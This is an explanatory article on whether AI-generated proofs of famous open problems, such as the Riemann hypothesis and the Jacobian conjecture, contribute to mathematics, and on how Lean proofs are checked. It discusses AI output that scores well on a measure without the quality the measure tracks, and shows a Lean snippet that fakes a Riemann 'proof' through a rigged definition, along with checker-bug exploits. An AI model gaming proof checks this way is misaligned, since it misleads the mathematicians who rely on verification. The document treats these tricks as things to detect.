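# Whether AI-generated proofs of open problems are real contributions to mathematics

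## What it means to contribute to mathematics, and how proofs are checked

In 2026 AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics, and mathematicians and philosophers disagree about whether such solutions are contributions to the subject. They disagree most sharply over the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of the prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann made in 1859. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had worked out with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who compiled the code independently, called the result "an historic moment", according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann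 Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight they can share, and that this one gives them none.

An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question whose answer nobody has proved. Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more, was an open problem for more than 350 years. A single counterexample would have refuted it, but no amount of testing could establish it, because there are infinitely many cases. That required a proof, which is an argument that derives a claim by logical steps from axioms and earlier theorems. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995.

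### How an informal proof becomes accepted

Until recently, almost every proof was informal, meaning an argument in ordinary mathematical prose that people write and other people check. No official body decides whether these proofs are correct. The author usually explains the argument in talks to specialists, posts a draft online (a preprint) and submits it to a journal, whose editor asks one or more experts to referee it. Referees are volunteers and get little credit. After publication, other mathematicians use the theorem in their own proofs, which is a further check because an error in a much-used theorem tends to surface when a result that depends on it goes wrong. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the process usually takes months for a significant result.

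De Toffoli and Duede describe informal proofs as full of tacit assumptions and gaps, with occasional small mistakes, and dependent on what the reader already knows. These proofs still produce an unusual degree of agreement. According to Klowden and Tao (2026) in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, this is because anyone who doubts a step can in principle insist that the author spell it out. In 2011 Edward Nelson claimed that the Peano axioms, the standard rules of arithmetic, contradict one another. Hardly anyone believed this, but the dispute ended only when other mathematicians pointed out a subtle flaw in his argument and Nelson accepted the correction and withdrew the claim.

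In practice, few readers check every line of a proof. Papers in some fields now run past a hundred pages, and Klowden and Tao report that referees often check line by line only when the result is important. Otherwise, referees rely on what Klowden and Tao call "smell", an experienced reader's early sense of whether an argument is convincing. A proof smells better if it explains how it works, including which step is the most important, which is new and which is routine. A reader who understands the strategy can also usually fix a misplaced sign without losing the theorem. So mathematicians have long used their understanding of an argument as evidence that it is correct. Text from AI models weakens that evidence, because the models learn to produce writing that resembles correct proofs, and polished writing is therefore little evidence that the argument holds.

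### Formal proofs, Lean and Mathlib

A formal proof spells out every step in a logical language so that a program, called a proof assistant, can check them all. On the standard account, as De Toffoli and Duede give it, an informal proof establishes its conclusion because someone could, in principle, turn it into a formal one. The proof assistant most popular among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013.

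A very small theorem shows how it works. In words: if two claims p and q both hold, then q and p both hold. The proof is that we have assumed both, so we can state them in the other order. In Lean:

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  exact ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. `Prop` marks p and q as propositions, `∧` means "and", and `→` means "implies". The last two lines are the proof. `intro h` assumes that p and q both hold and names this assumption `h`. The last line builds "q and p" from the right half of `h` followed by the left half. If the halves were in the wrong order, the line would prove "p and q", a different statement, and Lean would stop with an error.

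Proofs of research theorems work the same way but are far longer, and they build on earlier results. Mathlib, the shared library that Lean's users began in 2017, lets an author cite a known theorem instead of proving it again. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the library contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. It covers most of undergraduate mathematics and a substantial part of what graduate students learn, but only selected research topics (Taylor, 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician*).

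Writing formal proofs used to be slow. Hales gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack equal spheres, whose formal proof took about 20 years of human labor. In March 2026 Klowden and Tao still estimated that formalizing a proof took five to ten times as long as writing it in the ordinary way. Autoformalization, in which an AI system translates an informal argument into a formal proof, has since changed this. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had done this for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines. Taylor, who has little programming experience, had two joint papers formalized in Lean within a month of first trying it with AI models, and says that about ten hours of classes were enough preparation to check that the models had formalized the papers correctly.

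Someone must still check that the formal statement is the one its author meant, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement as written. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He writes Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as a claim about all natural numbers a, b and c. The code compiles without error, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A trained reader spots this in two lines of code, but other statements are much harder to read. A recent formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, rests on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Mathlib.

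Buzzard therefore wants four questions answered before anyone relies on the words "checked in Lean".

- Does the formal statement match the claim in ordinary language? When OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written papers in October 2026, about 290 came with Lean code, and in some 38 of those the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did.
- Does the code compile? Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores.
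- Does the code prove that statement, with nothing missing? Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a proof that is still to come, as Abramov (2025) shows in *The Math Is Haunted*.
- Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean itself? Earlier in 2026 someone announced a Lean-verified disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known puzzle about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding one. The argument depended on such a bug and failed once the developers had fixed it.

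The usual defense against bugs is to run the proof through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, as the Lean and Mathlib communities did for the Riemann proof. A theorem that passes all four tests is about as certain as mathematics gets, but a person could run them all without learning why the theorem is true.

### Three questions inside one dispute

People arguing about AI proofs often confuse three questions: whether the AI's output is a proof, whether it adds to mathematics, and who contributed it. Answering one does not necessarily settle the others, as an invented example shows.

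Suppose that a student, Ana, types one sentence asking an AI model to settle an old question about networks. The model returns two million lines of Lean, and the code passes all four of Buzzard's tests. Specialists had always assumed that the answer was yes and had never needed it for anything, so they carry on without reading the code. Many mathematicians would agree that Ana has a proof but struggle to name anything it has added, beyond shortening the list of open problems. Three years later Boris, who works in another field, reads the code and finds a new way of cutting up networks, which he uses to solve several problems of his own. The proof is the same, but mathematics has now gained a good deal from it. Ana, Boris, the company that built the model and the mathematicians whose papers it learned from all have some claim to that contribution, and the correctness of the proof doesn't determine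 whose claim is strongest.

Work can also contribute to mathematics without being a proof. Klowden and Tao observe that a flawed argument is sometimes valuable because it reveals a promising approach.

Some correct proofs have added little. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, expect the code for Fermat's Last Theorem to have little lasting value, though it is impressive. They are more critical of an AI-generated proof that the company Math, Inc. produced in February 2026 for a theorem on packing spheres in eight dimensions. A team of mathematicians was already carefully formalizing that theorem, and found it easier to throw the AI's code away than to clean it up. But nobody seriously doubted either theorem, so these examples are of limited use for judging proofs of open problems, where mathematicians learn from the check itself whether the result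 holds. Avigad and colleagues acknowledge this for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, where the Lean proof left little doubt about an argument that people mostly could not follow in prose.

Whether such a result contributes to mathematics depends on the criterion, and four are common in the debate. Under the proof criterion, a correct proof of a new result is a contribution, whoever or whatever found it. Under the understanding criterion, a result contributes only as far as people come to understand more through it. Under the tool-building criterion, a solution's worth lies in the methods, concepts and questions it adds. Under the participation criterion, contributing means taking part in a community of people doing mathematics and answering to them for one's work. Ana's file meets the proof criterion on the day it appears, but meets the tool-building criterion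 only after Boris has read it. If she cannot explain the argument or respond to questions about it, it is doubtful that she ever meets the participation criterion.

### Why one goal used to stand in for the rest

Mathematicians seldom had to choose among these criteria before. De Toffoli and Duede point out that, for most of the subject's history, a person could not prove a new theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. The author of a proof therefore understood something new, had usually developed a method, and could explain both to colleagues, so solving a problem was good evidence that the other criteria were met too.

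Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, makes a broader version of this point. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an essay that grew out of a lecture at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians, gives a partial list of mathematicians' goals and encourages readers to extend it. Mathematicians want to solve open problems, develop new theories and techniques, and understand the world. They also want to sustain a community, train successors who will eventually decide the subject's direction, add to a shared body of knowledge that grows over generations, and make things of lasting beauty.

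Tao argues that these goals used to advance together. Someone working on a hard problem would invent a technique, other researchers would take it up and teach it to students, textbooks would follow, and sometimes the theory turned out to be useful in an unrelated field. Because progress on one goal usually brought progress on the others, mathematicians could treat one or two as proxies for all of them. They had little reason to write the other goals down or say how much each mattered.

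Proxies of this kind are vulnerable to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Tao quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Exam results, for instance, are a fair guide to the quality of teaching until schools begin to teach to the exam. Tao sees two reasons why AI is especially likely to cause this in mathematics. First, generative AI optimizes for output that appears satisfactory, so it tends to find results that score well on a measure but lack the quality the measure is supposed to track. Second, AI companies earn money and attention from achievements that are easy to announce and compare, such as solving a famous open problem.

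The technical reason applies only partly to formal proofs. A proof that passes Buzzard's tests is almost certainly correct, but it may lack the other qualities on Tao's list. A system that searches for any argument Lean will accept does not need to find one that people can follow, teach or reuse. The economic reason applies in full, because a verified solution to a famous problem makes an even better announcement than an unverified one.

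The process began before AI. Tao mentions earlier signs of strain, including a growing literature, longer and more specialized proofs, and too few referees. AI proofs also don't always separate the goals. Avigad and colleagues find "astonishing and important mathematics" in OpenAI's October papers but call most of the write-ups impenetrable. They praise two other AI results, OpenAI's on the unit distance conjecture in geometry and Anthropic's on the density of the zeros of Riemann's zeta function. Both added to mathematicians' understanding, and others have built on them.

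## AI solutions of 2026 that serve as test cases

Debates about AI proofs mostly concern the same few results, which differ a good deal in how easily they can be checked and how much human guidance the model received. A calculus student can check one of them by hand, while another arrived as computer code that nobody had read in full. In one case a mathematician steered the model for weeks, and in others somebody entered a single prompt.

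### The unit distance problem (OpenAI, May)

Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* explains the problem with nine dots, to be placed on a sheet of paper so that as many pairs as possible are exactly an inch apart. Nine dots in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how fast the maximum number of such pairs grows with the number of dots, n.

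A large square grid of n dots gives about 2n pairs at distance 1, because each dot has four nearest neighbors and every pair has two ends. Erdős improved on this by choosing a different distance as the unit. On a grid with spacing 1, the point (1, 2) lies at distance √5 from the origin, since 1² + 2² = 5. So do (2, 1) and the mirror images of both, which makes eight points. If we shrink the grid until √5 becomes 1, each dot away from the edge has eight partners instead of four. Using √65 as the unit gives each such dot 16 partners, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². By choosing such numbers well, Erdős got about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and he conjectured that it must do so for every arrangement.

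On May 20, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's proof constructs an arrangement with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. The proof gives no value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton showed that 0.014 works. The gain is small, since n^0.014 is about 1.2 for a million dots and about 25 for 10^100 dots. It still refutes the conjecture, because the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount instead of approaching 1 as n grows. The true rate of growth remains unknown. The best proven upper bound, which dates from 1984, is about n^(4/3).

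Erdős's method relies on how whole numbers factor in the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. For example, 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and a number with more factors of this kind is a sum of two squares in more ways. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems that have richer symmetries. It then used tools from algebraic number theory, including Golod–Shafarevich theory, to prove that the systems it needed exist. Number theorists knew these tools well but had not expected them to apply to a question about dots in the plane.

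OpenAI was testing a general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős's problems, chosen by people, when the model produced an informal proof that solved this one. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it, which OpenAI published with the proof and a shortened record of the model's reasoning. After checking the proof, OpenAI also measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing, but its announcement does not give the cost of the work.

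### The Jacobian conjecture (Claude, July)

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers and return a list of the same length, computing each entry with a polynomial. With one variable, a polynomial whose derivative is a nonzero constant must be a straight line, ax + b, which is easy to invert. With several variables, the derivative is a table of partial derivatives called the Jacobian matrix, and the map is invertible near any point where the determinant of this matrix isn't zero. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map has a polynomial inverse. This would mean that such a map never sends two different points to the same place.

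On July 20, Levent Alpöge announced a map in three variables that is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. According to Weinreich's essay *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which opposes any use of AI in mathematics, Alpöge made the announcement on Twitter.

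The solution is short enough to print. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on Terence Tao's blog What's new, gives the map in full. With x, y and z for the three variables, it is:

```
F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

To refute the conjecture, we need to check that F sends two different points to the same point and that its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant.

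The first check is arithmetic. At the point (0, 0, −1/4) every term with an x or a y vanishes, so F = (−1/4, 0, 0). At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2) we have xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and:

```
F₁ = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
F₂ = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0
```

F also sends (−1, 3/2, 13/2) there, because reversing the signs of x and y doesn't change F₁ and reverses the signs of F₂ and F₃, which are zero. So F sends three points to (−1/4, 0, 0).

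The second check is long if we multiply everything out, but a change of variables shortens it. Where x is not zero, let w = 1/x, s = y + 1/x and r = 2x − 3x²y − x³z. Substituting these back in confirms that:

```
F₁ = sw + s² − rs³
F₂ = 2w + 4s − 3rs²
F₃ = r
```

We now have two maps in a row, one from (x, y, z) to (w, s, r) and one from (w, s, r) to F, and the determinant of the whole is the product of their determinants. In the first map, w depends only on x, and s only on x and y. Its matrix is therefore triangular, and the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries: (−1/x²) · 1 · (−x³) = x. In the second map F₃ is simply r, which leaves a two-by-two determinant in w and s:

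```
s(4 − 6rs) − 2(w + 2s − 3rs²) = −2w = −2/x
```

The product of x and −2/x is −2, so the determinant of F is −2 wherever x ≠ 0. Because the determinant is a polynomial, it must also equal −2 where x = 0. This refutes the conjecture in three dimensions and therefore in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional case is still open.

The same variables help to explain why three points map to the same target. Solving the second equation for w and substituting it into the first gives rs³ − 2s² + F₂s − 2F₁ = 0. For a given target, this is a cubic in s, which typically has three solutions, and each solution leads back to one starting point.

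Checking the map is far easier than finding it. The Jacobian determinant of a map of this degree can have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant one, and all of them must be zero. Each of the three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust, so a blind search would almost certainly have failed, according to the post on What's new. Lean versions of the check appeared on the day of the announcement, and Ramos and his two colleagues confirmed it in Isabelle, another proof assistant, the next day.

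### Blow-up in the Navier–Stokes equations (OpenAI, September)

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves:

```
∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f        ∇·u = 0
```

Here u is the velocity of the fluid at each place and time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any external force. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. The open problem was whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where quantities such as the velocity become infinite after a finite time. Mathematicians call the second possibility blow-up.

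A much simpler equation shows how a solution can blow up. If a quantity y grows at the rate y², starting from 1, then y = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at time 1. If we add friction, so that the rate is y² − νy, then y dies away when it starts below ν but still blows up when it starts above ν. In the Navier–Stokes equations, the term (u·∇)u corresponds to y² and ν∆u to the friction. These terms act on a whole field of velocities at once, and for most of the problem's history nobody could prove which one dominates.

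The Clay Mathematics Institute made the Navier–Stokes problem one of its Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution. On September 8, OpenAI announced that solutions to the equations can blow up. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 AI agents, all running on an unreleased model. The newsletter Understanding AI estimated the cost at millions of dollars.

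The agents had earlier work to build on. Clay's official statement of the problem accepts a blow-up in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and mathematicians had been making progress on such flows. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had laid the groundwork. A day before OpenAI's announcement, *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* (Tao, 2026) described very recent work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University that built on theirs. The new work covered several related equations, including the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity.

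OpenAI's solution consists of a written argument and a Lean proof. Torres summarizes an October paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which shows that the two don't correspond. The Lean check therefore supports the theorem but does not establish that the written argument is sound.

### OpenAI's October release

On October 6, OpenAI published several hundred mathematical results at once. The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating': Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) reports more than 350 results, and Quanta's count, which Torres cites, is 377. *This is normal bad work* (Huiberts, 2026) counts 372 and complains that OpenAI spread them over 719 PDF files.

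The best-known result concerns the Riemann zeta function. This function takes complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and the places where it equals zero control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. All the zeros that matter have a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that this real part is always exactly 1/2. The weaker "quasi-Riemann hypothesis" is that it never exceeds some fixed number θ below 1. Earlier mathematicians had shown that no zero has real part 1, but they could not rule out zeros whose real parts get closer and closer to 1.

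The count of primes up to a number x differs from the standard estimate by at most about x^θ, ignoring smaller factors. There are about 4 × 10^97 primes below 10^100. Under the Riemann hypothesis, the estimate of that count is off by at most about 10^50. If θ were 0.9, for example, the bound would be about 10^90, which is weaker but still far better than anything mathematicians could prove before.

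According to Torres's summary of Quanta's reporting, most of the October results each came from a single prompt. Typically, then, people chose a question and gave it to the model, and most of the reading and checking came after publication. The results were published as prose papers, and formal proofs accompanied about a third of them, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. Buzzard's count of about 290 papers is higher, perhaps because OpenAI published far more files than results.

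The Straits Times reports that some papers were later corrected or withdrawn, and Huiberts alleges that the release contained errors serious enough to justify retraction. She also objects that OpenAI did little to attribute ideas or explain which steps were new.

### Quantum Yang–Mills theory (OpenAI, October)

Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists have used its quantum version successfully for decades without a proof that the theory makes mathematical sense. They often compute with it by replacing space and time with a grid of points, which leaves only a finite number of quantities to average over. As they make the grid finer, the answers settle down. One way to prove that the theory exists is to prove that the answers converge as the spacing shrinks to zero, and that their limit obeys the rules of quantum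 mechanics and relativity.

Clay's prize problem on Yang–Mills theory requires a proof that the theory exists in four dimensions, three of space and one of time, and that it has a "mass gap", which means that every state other than empty space has at least some fixed positive amount of energy. On October 26, OpenAI released a proof of existence for the "pure" theory, which leaves out quarks. The mass gap was still open in late November.

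OpenAI's proof of the existence of quantum Yang-Mills theory came with a computer check. A committee of five outside experts then studied the proof and accepted it in November, as Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. Much of what the proof relies on came from earlier human work. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee faulted OpenAI for not crediting that work properly.

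### The Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude, November)

Alpöge has said that as a student he secretly planned to attack this problem decades later and tried to learn every tool that might help. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he is a number theorist and a junior fellow at the Harvard Society of Fellows who now works at Anthropic. By autumn 2026 he had been working with Claude on various problems for some months.

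Work on the proof itself took about six weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, says that the timeline in Alpöge's announcement runs from October 6 to November 16. The timeline begins with an argument from OpenAI's October release, so one of the six results helped to produce another.

That argument resembled a method of the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov. Mathematicians proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis long ago for function fields, a setting in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method for that version needs an upper limit on the number N of certain points, so he built a polynomial of degree D with a repeated root, of multiplicity m, at each point. A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counting repeats, so N can't exceed D/m. If the degree is 1,000 and each point is a root 50 times over, there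 are at most 20 points. For a given degree, a higher multiplicity gives a lower limit. The method detects repeated roots by taking derivatives, which polynomials have but whole numbers don't.

Alpöge and Claude found a substitute. They had combined two ideas, one of them new, in a simplified setting, and Alpöge guided the work toward a similar but harder setting. There they used theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with a different kind of symmetry. Each lift in a chain supplies something like one more repetition of a root. Claude suggested using about √X lifts for a sum over whole numbers up to X, or a thousand for a sum up to a million. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and he admits that he has little mastery of some of the theory in the later stages.

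It is hard to say how much of this depended on Alpöge. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage writes in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) that Alpöge is perhaps the most adept person at getting new theorems out of AI, but doesn't know how much of that is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing power. Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing capacity he used, according to Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a post on a personal blog.

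The announcement was a four-page note that described the discovery, sketched the idea and linked to the Lean code. Alpöge and Claude had produced prose versions that ran to more than 250,000 pages. By Alpöge's account, the first theorem in one of them began by observing that a number other than 1/2 is either larger or smaller than 1/2. He judged such text unfit to publish, so he released the formal proof without a paper and promised to learn the argument properly and write it up.

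In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026), who ran his own check at the University of Waterloo, counts 175,187 files in the proof. It covers the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 19. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) estimates that the proof's 17 million lines exceed all the Lean code that people have written. Reading them nonstop at one line a second would take more than six months. Within five days, some of Alpöge's colleagues had posted a version of about 76,000 lines.

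### Which of the results a person can check

Alpöge announced the Riemann proof on the same day as two other AI-assisted results. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ordered the three by how "digested" they were, meaning how far people had worked them into a form that others can follow. He put first a proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu that Euler's equations can blow up without outside force. People can read that proof, and it also has a Lean version.

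A proof by Alpöge and Buckmaster that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without an outside force comes second. This is a stronger result than OpenAI's in September. A computer first finds an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. Tao considers the paper "technically human-readable", with a broadly clear strategy, but thinks it needs to be written up properly. The Riemann proof comes last because it exists only in Lean, though Tao notes that people can at least ask its human author questions.

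The six results in this section can be ordered similarly, from one that anybody can check by hand to one that only a machine could check when it came out.

| Result | Form on release | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture | Three short polynomials | By hand, with first-year calculus |
| Unit distance problem | Prose proof and a companion paper | By reading it, for a specialist |
| October release | Hundreds of papers, some with formal proofs | Paper by paper |
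| Yang–Mills existence | Computer-checked proof | By machine, with review by experts |
| Navier–Stokes blow-up | Lean proof and a written argument that differs from it | By machine for the theorem |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines of Lean | By machine only |

The order in the middle of the table is approximate. The October release has no single place because its papers range from readable ones to ones that specialists found impenetrable. Yang–Mills ranks above Navier–Stokes mainly because a committee has gone through the proof.

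The proofs that people helped more to find were not always easier to understand. OpenAI's model worked out the unit distance proof without human guidance, and specialists could read it at once. Alpöge guided Claude for six weeks to a proof that he had not yet mastered when he released it.

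## The view that a correct proof is enough

Under the proof criterion, the Riemann proof counts as a contribution even though nobody could read it when it came out. Mathematicians had wondered for 167 years whether the hypothesis was true, and now they know it is. Olle Häggström (2026) took roughly this view in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, two days after the announcement. He had called OpenAI's October release arguably the most earth-shattering event in the history of mathematics, and he now thought Alpöge's result might deserve that description instead. He relied on experts who had double-checked the Lean certificate, although not even Alpöge could then explain the whole argument.

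On the day the proof was announced, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) bet in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that it would stand. He bet on it because nobody had yet had to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had already failed. But he expects a correct proof to satisfy mathematicians only when they can "explain and distill and reconstruct the ideas for themselves", which he thinks will probably take years.

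The usual form of this view is that a correct proof is enough for a contribution, and that understanding is a further good which may come later. Few people hold that a correct proof is the only thing of value. In one statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge on "this achievement" and looked forward to other people explaining the ideas. Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, says that what matters to him about mathematics is its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization", which is a reason to put correctness first. An engineer who uses a theorem, for example, needs it to be true but seldom needs to know why it is.

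The case also rests on the logical point that a proof's validity depends only on its axioms, steps and conclusion. If somebody had found the 17 million lines of Lean on an unlabeled hard drive, the checkers would return the same result, and number theorists could cite the theorem right away. Mathematicians already judge human proofs this way, without asking whether the idea came in a dream or after ten years of work. Who wrote a proof does matter as evidence when the checking is incomplete, since a referee reasonably trusts a careful author more than a careless one. Once a program has checked every step, that evidence is no longer needed.

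### What follows from the Riemann hypothesis

Maier notes that thousands of published results have the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then X". Now that the hypothesis is a theorem, each X is too, and nobody has to revisit the old papers or understand the new proof to conclude this.

Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x differs from the standard estimate by less than (√x · ln x)/(8π) for every x ≥ 2,657. For x = 1,000,000 that bound is about 550. The estimate is 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, so the actual error is 130. We can count the primes below a million directly, but under the hypothesis the bound also holds for numbers far too large to count that way.

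Guy Robin's theorem of 1984 concerns σ(n), the sum of the divisors of n. For example, σ(12) = 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28. Robin proved that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the inequality

```
σ(n) < e^γ · n · ln(ln n)    for every n > 5040
```

where γ is about 0.577. At n = 5,040 the inequality narrowly fails, because σ is 19,344 and the right-hand side is about 19,237. At n = 10,080 it holds, with 39,312 against about 39,877. Before November nobody could rule out an exception somewhere further along. Maier reports that the inequality has also gone through Lean, in a combination of Alpöge's proof with an earlier formalization of the equivalence.

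Gary Miller's test for prime numbers, also from 1976, depends on the generalized Riemann hypothesis. If n is composite, a quick calculation with some smaller number, called a witness, shows that it is. Eric Bach later showed that, if the hypothesis is true, every composite n has a witness no larger than 2(ln n)². If a 100-digit number has no witness among the first 106,000 or so candidates, it must then be prime. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a test that needs no hypothesis, but it is slower than Miller's.

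Some famous conditional theorems remain conditional because Alpöge's proof covers only the zeta function and Dirichlet L-functions. In 1967, Christopher Hooley assumed the hypothesis for the zeta functions of certain number fields and proved that, for infinitely many primes, the powers of 2 leave every possible nonzero remainder when divided by the prime. This happens for 5, where the remainders are 2, 4, 3 and 1, but not for 7, where they are only 2, 4 and 1. According to Neal McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), the company Axiom extended the method to some number fields within ten days, although its result still assumes three published theorems.

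### How people checked the Riemann proof

All this depends on the proof being correct. Kevin Buzzard had published his four questions about Lean proofs eight days before Alpöge released his proof. Lean's reference manual recommends similar caution. It distinguishes "honest" proofs, which may contain mistakes, from "malicious" ones, which may exploit the system, and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones.

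**Does the formal statement match the intended one?** Alpöge did not write his own version of the hypothesis. He used one that was already in Mathlib and that experts had vetted. In slightly simplified form, it reads:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The Lean definition of the Riemann hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeros at the negative even numbers are the "trivial" ones, which the hypothesis leaves out. The function is infinite at 1, but Lean must assign it some value there, so the definition excludes that point too.

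These three lines are safe only because `riemannZeta` means what it should. Here is how somebody could cheat:

```
noncomputable def zeta (s : ℂ) : ℂ := 1

theorem riemann (s : ℂ) (h : zeta s = 0) : s.re = 1 / 2 := by
  simp [zeta] at h
```

The first line defines a function called `zeta` that always equals 1. (The word `noncomputable` means Lean doesn't have to run it.) The theorem looks like the Riemann hypothesis, but this function has no zeros. The last line replaces `zeta s` with 1, which turns the assumption `h` into 1 = 0, and anything follows from a false assumption. Lean accepts the proof because it is valid, but the proof isn't about the zeta function. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built similar files that appear to prove 2 + 2 = 5. Three such tricks with definitions passed every automated kernel check, and only a person reading the definitions could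 catch them. In a 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Jason Rute described a related trick, in which contradictory assumptions placed before a theorem make it trivially true.

The definitions needed to state the Riemann hypothesis were easy to read, but those for other theorems are much harder. In Xena, Buzzard discusses Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. He had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it, presumably because a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false.

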